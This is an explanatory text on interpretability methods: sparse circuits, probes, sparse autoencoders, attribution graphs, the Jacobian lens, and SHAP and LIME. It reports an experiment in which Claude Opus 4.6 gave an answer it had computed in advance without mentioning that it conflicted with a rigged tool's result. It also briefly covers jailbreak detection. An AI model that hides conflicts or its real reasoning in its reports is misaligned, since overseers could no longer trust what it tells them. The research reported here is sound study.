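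The circuits themselves are also open to some doubt. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on three language tasks and again found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search for circuits also succeeded on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue "when rita went to the woods" with "when" for a woman's name and "is" for a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10. Since the model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things. Drori attributes the problem to the search, not sparse training. Drori also switched off unused nodes instead of holding them at their averages, and suspects that using averages might have given larger but more faithful circuits.

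Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights rather than circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then checked the rule on new text. One weight in the OpenAI model mattered at the words "import" and "from". By their strictest measure, they found a reliable rule for 15% of the nonzero weights in the OpenAI model and 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. (The abstract's figure of 12 to 31% for sparse models does not match the paper's table.) Sparse training clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still had no short description. Even a good rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rules could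 also refer only to nearby words, so they may have missed some weights with a more complicated role.

Other researchers try to make existing dense models readable, which would avoid training a sparse one from scratch. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into sums of simple pieces, only a few of which matter for any one input. To check that the other pieces are unnecessary, their program searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage. This is a much harder test than removing all of them at once, and it guards against the kind of false circuit that Drori found. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which presents a competing method, says the first method's results are uninterpretable on larger models.

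In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each of the 48 dense attention and feedforward matrices of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with the product of two sparse ones. After further training, the resulting model predicted text about as well as one they had trained to be sparse from the start, and it needed less than 1% as much training text. But only about 68% of the weights in that comparison model were zero, a much smaller share than in OpenAI's sparsest models. In a model with 27 billion parameters, they replaced only one matrix at a time, so nobody yet knows whether the method can make a whole model of that size readable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limited the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights, which makes the neurons easier to interpret.

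### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that developers should use readable models from the start for high-stakes decisions, such as bail or medical treatment. She says that complicated models are not necessarily more accurate, and that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features, such as age and number of arrests. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Reading the models helped her team correct the data and drop false assumptions, which improved accuracy more than the choice of method did.

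Her next premise is that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would be the same as the model, and nobody would need the black box. An approximation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and even one that agrees every time may use different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and this collinearity could have given race a misleading weight in the approximation even if COMPAS never used race.

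The remaining premises concern how models and explanations are used. An explanation can be accurate but too incomplete to help. For example, a map may highlight the same part of a photograph as evidence for both a husky and a flute. Judges and doctors often know things that are not in the data, but they can't tell how to combine this knowledge with a score unless they know what the score already includes. COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 answers, and if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. When something goes wrong, the developer has to troubleshoot both the model and its explanation.

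Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law could forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require organizations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Even the weaker rule could matter, since *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable model.

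The standard reply is that readable models are less accurate. Dam and colleagues say that simple models require "a sacrifice for accuracy", but they give no measurements. They next cite a tuned older method that beat deep learning at linking related programming questions. This doesn't show how accurate readable models are, because they count the older method as a black box too. Rudin's best-known counterevidence is that the three-rule list was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. But she notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it does not show that three rules can match the best machine learning. She also cites other studies of re-arrest in which readable and standard methods performed about equally.

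Her claim that explanations must be unfaithful is too strong as a general rule. "Asthma lowered this patient's score by 0.7" is exactly true of the simple pneumonia formula, though it leaves out most of the calculation. Her claim applies best to explanations that use a separate, simpler model to imitate the original, which is the kind she mainly has in mind.

Scale is a more serious difficulty. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images, and says only that developers can build some forms of interpretability into such models without losing accuracy. For language, with current methods, a readable sparse transformer needs at least 100 times as much computation as a dense one of the same ability. Rudin's proposed law would not forbid a large language model, because no readable model performs as well. A hospital with a table of patient records, by contrast, can train an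 additive model and a neural network on the same records and compare their errors before it decides whether it needs the network.

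## Nodes and learned features inside a neural network

If the hospital does need a network, its developers can study the activations as well as the weights, to see what the network computed for a particular patient. Researchers look for "features" in these activations, but the word has three meanings. An input feature is a column in the data, such as age. Some researchers also use "feature" for whatever a single neuron responds to, which for the second node of the pneumonia network is mostly age in patients without asthma. A *learned feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a *direction*, which is a particular weighted sum of many neurons' activations.

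The pneumonia network contains one such direction, because its score depends on half the sum of its nodes' activations. This value is 0.3 for the 70-year-old with asthma and 1 for the same patient without asthma. It measures risk, which neither node does alone. For example, the first node has the same activation for both patients.

### Inspecting single neurons

A developer can work out by hand what two nodes respond to, but an image network may have thousands. *Feature visualization*, which researchers at Google popularized in 2017, generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The program starts with random noise, then repeatedly calculates how each pixel affects the activation and adjusts the pixels slightly to increase it. The image may end up full of fur, wheels or eyes, and a person then names the pattern. However, the image shows what produces the neuron's most extreme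 response, and it doesn't look like a photograph.

*Network dissection*, which researchers at MIT published in the same year, uses real photographs in which people have outlined objects and materials. It marks the areas where a neuron is most active and measures how well they match the outlines. If the neuron's areas cover 200 pixels, the lamps cover 300 and 100 pixels belong to both, the overlap is 100 out of 400, or 25%. The method names the neuron after the concept it matches best, as long as the overlap passes a threshold. The original threshold was only 4%, so a neuron labeled a "lamp detector" could match lamps only loosely. The method also can't find a concept that nobody has outlined.

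Giving a neuron a single name works only if it has a single meaning. In 2020, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. A developer who labelled this neuron "cat" after seeing a few examples would mistake its response to a car for a sign of a cat.

### Looking for a direction

A *linear probe* is a small model used to detect one chosen property from the activations of many neurons at once. The developer runs labelled examples through the network, records the activations at one layer and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. The probe has the same form as the simple pneumonia formula, and training it doesn't change the network. If the probe also predicts the labels of new examples, the activations contain information about the property that can be extracted with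 a weighted sum.

A probe can find information in a network's activations that the network doesn't use. Suppose the pneumonia network had a third hidden node that outputs 1 for patients who arrive at night and 0 for everyone else, with an outgoing weight of 0. A probe could identify the patients who arrived at night perfectly, although the node has no effect on any patient's predicted risk. In a large network, few weights are exactly zero, so the developer has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

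*Concept activation vectors*, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, help a developer test whether a network's output depends on a chosen concept, such as whether its "zebra" score depends on stripes. The developer trains a probe to separate the activations for striped images from those for random images. The probe's weights give a direction for "striped". For each zebra photograph, the developer then calculates whether a tiny step in that direction would raise the score. If it would for 80 out of 100 photographs, the result is 0.8. Repeating the procedure with other random images shows whether the result could be a coincidence.

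Because the result concerns the output, it is better evidence that the network uses the feature than a probe's accuracy is. But the direction reflects every difference between the two sets of images. If most of the striped images showed animals and most of the random ones didn't, the direction would partly represent animals.

### Three features in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. Suppose a network that reads doctors' notes has to record whether a note mentions fever, mentions smoking or is in French. It has only two neurons for this, both of which can take negative values. It can place the three directions 120 degrees apart:

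| Learned feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fever | 1 | 0 |
| Smoking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| French | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three features, so no single label fits it. To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's number in the feature's row and adds the results. A note that mentions only fever produces activations of 1 and 0, which give readings of 1 for fever and −0.5 each for smoking and French. Replacing negative readings with zero, as the "max" does in the hidden nodes of the pneumonia network, removes the two false readings.

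If a note mentions both fever and smoking, their rows add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87. Fever and smoking now read as 0.5 each, half their full strength. French reads as −1, so the cut-off still removes it. If the note is also in French, the activations cancel to 0 and 0, as if none of the features were present.

This arrangement works as long as the features rarely occur together. If each appears independently in 1% of notes, only about 1% of the notes that contain any of these features contain more than one. If each appears independently in half of all notes, half of the notes contain at least two. Superposition therefore suits a network that has to represent many features, most of which are absent from any given input.

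### Sparse autoencoders

In the example, the three directions are known in advance. In a real network, the developer has only the activations and must work backwards to the directions. A *sparse autoencoder* attempts this. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the original network's activations from a small number of learned features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. The encoder takes a list of activations *x* and calculates how active each learned feature is:

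$$z = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder multiplies each learned feature's direction by its activation and adds them up to rebuild the original list:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one learned feature. Training adjusts both *W* tables and both constants *b* to reduce a loss with two parts, the squared error of the rebuilt activations and a penalty on the total activity of the learned features:

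$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the autoencoder already has the right three directions in both the encoder and the decoder, with all constants at 0. For the note that mentions only fever, *z* is (1, 0, 0). The decoder rebuilds the activations perfectly, so the loss is only the penalty of 0.1. For the note with fever and smoking, *z* is (0.5, 0.5, 0). The rebuilt activations are half as large as they should be, which gives an error of 0.25 and, with the penalty of 0.1, a loss of 0.35.

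Even the right directions therefore don't give the lowest loss. If the autoencoder had a fourth learned feature for "fever and smoking together", it could rebuild both notes exactly with one learned feature each. If fever and smoking often occur together, training may create this combined feature even though the network stores the two separately. The penalty also distorts the activations. For the note with only fever, an activation of 0.95 gives a slightly lower loss than 1. Some newer versions replace the penalty with a direct limit on the number of active features. TopK, for example, keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations for each input.

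In practice, the list of learned features is much longer than the list of activations. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, one of the models Korznikov and colleagues studied, one layer has 2,304 activations at each position in a text, and the autoencoder for that layer had 73,728 learned features. Training the autoencoder took about 12 hours on one graphics processor.

Korznikov and colleagues write that early studies of small language models found learned features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and learned up to 34 million features, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

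### How a learned feature gets its label

The autoencoder produces numbered features without names. Labelling them by hand would take too long, so researchers usually use a language model. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the standard procedure. Researchers give the language model texts where the feature is most active, less active and inactive, and ask what kind of text activates it. They then give the model new texts and ask it to estimate from the label how active the feature will be in each. The label's score is the rank correlation between these estimates and the true activations.

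A good average interpretability score can be misleading. Smith and colleagues imagine an autoencoder in which most features each respond to one pair of words, while a few incomprehensible features contribute nearly all of its output. The average would be excellent because the trivial features far outnumber the important ones. They recommend also reporting an average that gives more weight to frequently active features.

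### Do autoencoders find the right features?

Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could do anything useful better than simpler methods, so they tested them on detecting when someone asks a chat model for help with something harmful. They trained detectors on one set of requests and tested them on different requests with unfamiliar *jailbreaks*, or wording meant to get past a model's refusals. They expected detectors based on a few learned features to do better on the new requests, because relying on a few clear concepts should leave less room for accidental patterns.

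On the new data, a plain linear probe gave a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one with probability 0.999. The best single learned feature could not separate the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A full probe also did worse when the researchers trained it on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the originals, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded relevant information. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

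The autoencoder did reveal a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other differences before training the probes, so the probes benefited from the autoencoder too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also detect such accidental patterns. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe how promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing when they added a strong alternative for comparison.

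These comparisons favour the probe in one respect. A probe needs somebody to choose the concept and label examples of it, whereas an autoencoder can find a concept nobody had thought of. A developer who already knows what to look for should probably start with a probe, but one who doesn't know why a model is failing may still want the autoencoder's list of features.

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether such a list contains the network's real features. Nobody knows the real features of a language model, so they first made artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Each activation was a list of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of the directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them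 the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other types closely matched only three of the 3,200.

They then trained autoencoders on real language models, but held part of each one at or near random values. These partly random autoencoders did almost as well as ordinary ones on the usual tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
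|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of the labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the output by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

In one of the three random designs, the directions could still turn by up to about 37 degrees during training, so that design had some room to learn. A developer can't conclude from good scores on these tests that the features are the network's own, but the results also don't prove that ordinary autoencoders find nothing real. Research on the method continues, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June include a new version of it.

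### Tracing one prompt through the network

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced *attribution graphs*, which are meant to show how one active learned feature leads to another for a single prompt. A list of active features doesn't show these links. Input attribution scores only the inputs, while an attribution graph includes the steps between the inputs and the output.

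The researchers first train a *transcoder*, which imitates the calculation that a layer's neurons perform, using learned features that are easier to read. It is related to the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a layer's activations. Their version is called a cross-layer transcoder because a feature in one layer can contribute directly to several later layers. They substitute it for the neurons in an 18-layer language model and run the prompt.

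For that prompt, researchers hold fixed how much each attention head draws from each position. One feature's direct effect on a later feature is then its activation multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a connection strength of 0.3 contributes 0.6 to the later feature. The program repeats this calculation for every active feature, every piece of the prompt and every possible output. It also adds *error nodes* for any part of the original calculation that the transcoder failed to reproduce. The result is a graph of arrows from the prompt to the output, which researchers then prune and label. To check an arrow, a developer can use a tool such as *circuit-tracer* to change a feature's value and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

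*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) used such a graph to investigate a strange answer from Claude Opus 4.6. A user asked for a calculation and told the model to use a tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was processing the question. Both this early answer and the tool's result influenced the output, but the early answer did so more strongly. So the model had calculated the answer before it called the tool, and its reply gave no sign of this.

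A graph for one prompt may not apply to the next, but there are some signs of more general mechanisms. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison mentions Anthropic's finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. Researchers from five organizations, including Google DeepMind, have also replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring learned features.

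But the graphs give a satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the research. They also don't explain why an attention head attends to one word instead of another, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. When Anthropic released its tools, it said in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs only partially reveal the steps behind an output.

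### Words a model is ready to produce

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which proposed a way to get readable features without an autoencoder. Their technique looks for directions that make a model more likely to output a particular word, immediately or later in the text. They call it the *Jacobian lens*, after the mathematical name for a table of rates of change.

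At each position in a text, a language model keeps a list of numbers *h* that every layer reads and updates. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate how a tiny change at position *t* would affect the list in the final layer, at that position and all later ones. They average the results over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}} \quad \text{for } t' \geq t$$

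To read an activation, the method multiplies it by this table and applies the model's last step, which turns the final list into a score for every *token* (a word or piece of a word). The highest-scoring tokens serve as labels. The averaging separates a direction's usual effect on the model's words from its effect in one text.

When asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model answers 8, and "spider" appears among the top tokens in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed the answer to 6. Across 50 prompts that each require an unstated intermediate step, similar swaps produced the expected new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

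The researchers also tested whether these directions matter more than others that carry the same information. For each intermediate concept, they found a direction from average activations, much as a probe does, and split it into a part made up of Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The Jacobian-lens part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, which fell to 6% when they stopped the remainder from affecting the lens directions.

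Another of their experiments shows that a model can represent information without using it for a given task. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in one language and swapped the direction for that language with the direction for another, such as Spanish with French. When asked to name the language of a Spanish passage, the model now answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" about as often in every task, so a developer who had only read the activation might have assumed that the model relied on that representation each time.

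The lens's directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise. It can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers are working on finding those that correspond to longer phrases. The paper compares the lens's directions to the "global workspace" in a theory of which information in the brain is consciously accessible, but takes no position on whether models have experiences.

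Neel Nanda, one of the Google DeepMind researchers behind the earlier negative results, reviewed the paper at Anthropic's invitation. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he reports that he and his colleagues replicated the paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different company. But on some of their prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, which makes it harder to tell the two apart. He expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also to miss some concepts and show others that aren't there. He thinks its advantage is that it comes closer to measuring cause and effect than most other ways of finding directions, which rely on correlation and may also pick up concepts that merely tend to occur together.

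### Descriptions in sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the list of learned features with ordinary text. In their *natural language autoencoder*, one language model writes a description of an activation, and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model when the reconstruction is accurate. After training, the descriptions preserved about 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

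This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and some of their statements are plainly false. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text didn't mention. The share of false statements stayed about the same throughout training. Statements were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers could check such statements against the text, but they could not directly check statements about what the model had worked out from it.

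### Which methods are global and which are local

Most of these methods have a global part, which the developer prepares once, and a local part, which applies to a single input.

| Method | Global part | Local part |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization, network dissection | What a neuron responds to | None |
| Linear probe | The direction for a property | Its reading for one input |
| Concept activation vector | The share of a class whose score would rise | The effect on one image |
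| Sparse autoencoder | The learned features and their labels | The ones active for one input |
| Attribution graph | The transcoder | The graph for one prompt |
| Jacobian lens | The averaged table for each layer | The top tokens at one position |
| Natural language autoencoder | The two trained language models | The description of one activation |

Even the global parts don't provide a global explanation of the model's behaviour. A complete list of learned features would be like a list of the columns in the hospital's data without the formula that combines them.

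### Are the labels only guesses?

Feature labels come from people, or from language models imitating people, and may reflect the labeler more than the network. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". Labels based on a feature's strongest activations are especially doubtful, because Smith and colleagues report that weak activations often don't seem to have a clear meaning. A feature can also fail to activate where its label applies. If an autoencoder has separate features for "antibiotic" and "penicillin", the "antibiotic" feature may not activate when a note mentions penicillin. Researchers call this *feature absorption*.

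Researchers usually test a feature's label by changing the feature. If the label is right, the output should change in the way the label predicts. When Anthropic set the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried a similar test on a rhyme about a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description of an activation, rebuilt the activation from the edited text and pushed the model in the direction of the difference. The rhyme changed accordingly about half the time.

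This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the edit could have made the word "mouse" more likely whether or not the original activation represented a planned rhyme. In another of their experiments, the user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions contained a rule that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random push. This result is harder to explain as a boost to one word, because the edit did not mention any particular number.

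A label is also more convincing if it predicts several different effects. Gurnee and colleagues applied the same exchange, for example from France to China, to questions about a country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchange worked best for countries and badly for numbers, mostly because the original concept had been weak in the lens before the exchange.

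In the tests by Korznikov and colleagues, the partly random autoencoders changed a model's output just as well as ordinary ones did. A successful edit therefore shows that a direction affects the output, but not that the network uses that direction as a unit or that the label covers everything the direction does. A developer who wants to rely on a label should write down, before making an edit, what it should change and what it should leave unchanged, then compare the results with those of random edits of the same size.

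## Input-output relations: which inputs moved the output

Labels are less of a problem when a developer studies how the output depends on the inputs, because inputs such as age already have names. She can ask which inputs matter over all patients, or which ones moved the output for one patient. For one patient, the usual answer is an *attribution*, which scores each input feature by its contribution to the output. Several definitions of "contribution" are reasonable, and they can disagree even about a model with two or three inputs.

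### Importance over all patients

To find an input's *permutation importance*, the developer measures the model's error on a set of patient records, shuffles that input's values among the patients, and measures the error again. The importance is the rise in error. Rare conditions tend to get low scores because shuffling changes few patients' values. If 10% of patients have asthma, shuffling changes the asthma value of only about 18% of them, although the model may rely heavily on asthma for the patients who have it.

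A partial dependence plot sets every patient's age to 50, then 60 and so on, and averages the outputs at each age. This average can hide differences between patients. In the two-node pneumonia network, the effect of asthma grows with age. With equal numbers of patients aged 60, 70 and 80, the plot for asthma would show a drop of about 0.68, nearly twice the true effect at 60.

Both methods also create impossible patients when inputs overlap. Suppose again that the hospital records temperature in the ear and in the mouth, in degrees above 37 °C. A patient has 2 degrees of fever on both thermometers, and shuffling replaces the mouth reading with 0:

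| Weights for ear and mouth | Score from real readings | Score after shuffling the mouth reading |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 and −3 | 4 | 10 |

These three models make the same predictions when the thermometers agree, but the mouth thermometer has no importance in one and a great deal in another. For the model with weights of 5 and −3, a partial dependence plot for the mouth reading would fall by 3 points per degree, as if a higher mouth temperature protected people. These calculations are correct for the model, but they describe patients with a hot ear and a cool mouth. A developer who only wants to know whether temperature matters can shuffle both columns together, which gives the same result for all three models.

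*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of overlapping inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In the thermometer example, a model with weights of 2 and 0 relies on the ear, and an equally accurate model with weights of 0 and 2 relies on the mouth. A ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one to the other, so it isn't stable. A ranking that stays the same has to misdescribe one model or leave the two thermometers tied, which makes it incomplete. A proof-checking program has verified the four-line proof. For boosted trees, a common type of model that adds up many small decision trees, the paper also derives a ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) between the scores of two inputs with correlation ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, one input would score about five times as high as the other, although the formula needed adjusting to fit the paper's experiments.

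### Dividing up one patient's score

Overlap is not the only difficulty. Inputs can also act jointly, as in this invented variant of the pneumonia model, in which every input is 1 or 0:

$$\text{score} = -3 + 1.0 \times \text{old} + 1.2 \times \text{low blood pressure} + 0.8 \times \text{old} \times \text{low blood pressure} - 0.7 \times \text{asthma}$$

The 0.8 applies only to old patients with low blood pressure. A patient with none of the three conditions scores −3, and a patient with all three scores −0.7. How much of this 2.3 difference is due to old age?

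One approach is to remove one condition at a time from the patient who has all three. Removing old age lowers the score by 1.8, since the joint effect disappears too. Removing low blood pressure lowers it by 2.0, and removing asthma raises it by 0.7. The contributions of 1.8, 2.0 and −0.7 sum to 3.1 instead of 2.3 because the joint effect of 0.8 is counted twice. Adding one condition at a time to the patient with none misses the joint effect.

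*Shapley values*, the idea from game theory behind SHAP, divide the 2.3 exactly among the three conditions. Each condition's share is the average of what it adds across the six possible orders of adding them. Old age adds 1.0 if it comes before low blood pressure and 1.8 if it comes after. Each happens in three of the six orders, so the average is 1.4. Low blood pressure likewise averages 1.6, and asthma always contributes −0.7.

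| Question | Old age | Low blood pressure | Asthma | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does each condition add to a patient with none? | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.7 | 1.5 |
| What does removing each condition take away from this patient? | 1.8 | 2.0 | −0.7 | 3.1 |
| How can the whole difference be shared out? | 1.4 | 1.6 | −0.7 | 2.3 |

All three rows are correct. The developer needs the 2.0 if she wants to know what the model would output for the same patient with normal blood pressure, and the Shapley values if she wants contributions that sum to the total change in the output.

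Written out in full, the Shapley value of input *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all inputs, *S* is any set of inputs that leaves out *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP as a way to apply this formula to machine learning. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores must add up to the output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's score must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination.

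But the sharing hides the joint effect. A simpler model with weights of 1.4 for old age, 1.6 for low blood pressure and −0.7 for asthma would give this patient the same Shapley values, and removing low blood pressure from it would lower the score by only 1.6. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes this as a general limit of *heatmaps*, images that colour each pixel by its attribution. A heatmap does not show whether two pixels matter separately or only together.

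### What it means for an input to be absent

An input is easy to remove when it is 1 or 0, but a patient can't have no age. SHAP therefore averages over the values of other patients. In the simple pneumonia formula, whose score is a weighted sum, this gives each input its weight times its difference from the average:

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \text{average of } x_i)$$

If 10% of patients have asthma, a patient with asthma gets a SHAP value of −0.7 × (1 − 0.1) = −0.63 for that feature. A patient without asthma gets −0.7 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.07, so not having asthma counts as a small risk. In a hospital where 20% of patients have asthma, the same model would give −0.56 and 0.14. A developer who compares SHAP values from two hospitals has to check whether both used the same reference patients.

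When inputs overlap, she also has to decide whether one input may stand in for another. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by what the model would predict on average for patients who share the known inputs. In practice, most of their methods treat the inputs as independent, which is easier to calculate. Suppose the average fever is 0.5 degrees and a patient has 1.5 degrees on both thermometers. The scores for ear and mouth are:

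| Assumption | Model with weights 2 and 0 | Model with weights 5 and −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent thermometers | 2 and 0 | 5 and −3 |
| Each thermometer reveals the other's reading | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

Treating the thermometers as independent shows which one the model uses, but requires running the model on unrealistic patients. Using one thermometer's reading to infer the other's avoids such patients, but gives credit to a thermometer with a weight of zero. The independent version seems better for debugging here, because it identifies the model that would fail badly if the mouth thermometer broke.

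The Shapley values also depend on whether the output is a score or a probability. For the patient with all three conditions, the probability of death is 33.2%, compared with 4.7% for a patient with none. The Shapley values of the probability are 17.5 percentage points for old age, 19.3 for low blood pressure and −8.4 for asthma. The developer has to choose between the two scales, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same choice for LIME. The score suits a weighted sum better, since neither has an upper or lower limit, but people make decisions based on the probability.

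### LIME

To make LIME's altered copies of an input, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first divide it into parts that a person can recognize, such as words or patches of an image. Each copy has a random selection of the parts switched off. LIME runs the model on every copy, gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original, and looks for the weighted sum *g* that minimizes

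$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here *f*(*z*) is the model's output for the copy *z*, and *D* is the distance between the copy and the original *x*. The term Ω limits the number of parts that *g* may use. The developer chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weight drops with distance.

That choice can change the explanation. Suppose she runs all eight combinations of old age, low blood pressure and asthma through the variant model and fits *g* to the scores. If every copy counts equally, LIME gives 1.4, 1.6 and −0.7, which here equal the Shapley values. If she divides a copy's weight by four for each condition switched off, LIME gives 1.64, 1.84 and −0.7. If she puts almost all the weight on the nearest copies, the results approach 1.8, 2.0 and −0.7, the values from removing one condition at a time.

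The fitted sum may also differ from the model's output. With equal weights, *g* gives this patient a score of −0.9 instead of −0.7. Lundberg and Lee found a weighting that avoids this and always yields Shapley values, and they call the method Kernel SHAP. For three conditions, it gives equal weight to the six copies that lack one or two of them, and requires *g* to match the model exactly for the patient and for the copy with none of the conditions.

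With more inputs, the developer can't run every combination (30 conditions have over a billion combinations), so LIME draws a random sample. Ribeiro and colleagues consider their method fairly robust to this sampling, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies it as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations. A developer can run LIME several times to see which scores stay the same, though this may take a while for a large model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a model made of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes per prediction for Inception, an image network.

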